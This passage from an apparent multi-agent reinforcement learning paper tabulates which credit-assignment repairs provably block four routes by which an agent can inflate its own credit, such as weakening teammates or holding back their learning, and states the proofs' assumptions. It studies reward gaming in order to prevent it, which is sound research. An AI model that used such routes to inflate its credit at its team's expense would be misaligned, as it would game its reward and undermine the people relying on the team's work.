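The table shows whether each repair blocks each of the four routes to inflated credit. "Proven" means the agent's total equals the team's total minus a constant, or the average update follows the team's gradient. "Plausible" means the repair removes the incentive in the examples, but no proof covers the general case. "Open" means the agent can still gain.

The proofs assume that values are exact where a design needs them, that teammates respond during replays, and that baselines exclude teammates' replies to the action being scored. The proofs for the charge also assume that the rules about entry, exit and final states hold. All of the proofs concern agents' incentives rather than what they learn, so a learner with noisy estimates may still settle on poor behaviour.

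| Repair | Weakening teammates for later steps | Taking work a teammate would have done | Seeking states where the default fails | Holding back teammates' learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared team reward | Proven | Proven | Proven | Proven |
| Whole-episode replay with current teammates | Proven | Proven | Proven | Open |
| Charge for lost stand-alone value, V never updated | Proven | Proven | Proven | Proven |
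| The same charge, V relearned between episodes | Proven | Proven | Proven | Open |
| Archived teammates, credit summed over steps | Open | Plausible | Open | Plausible |
| Replay of the whole run with archived teammates | Proven | Proven | Proven | Proven |
| Credit used only as a baseline | Proven | Proven | Proven | Plausible |
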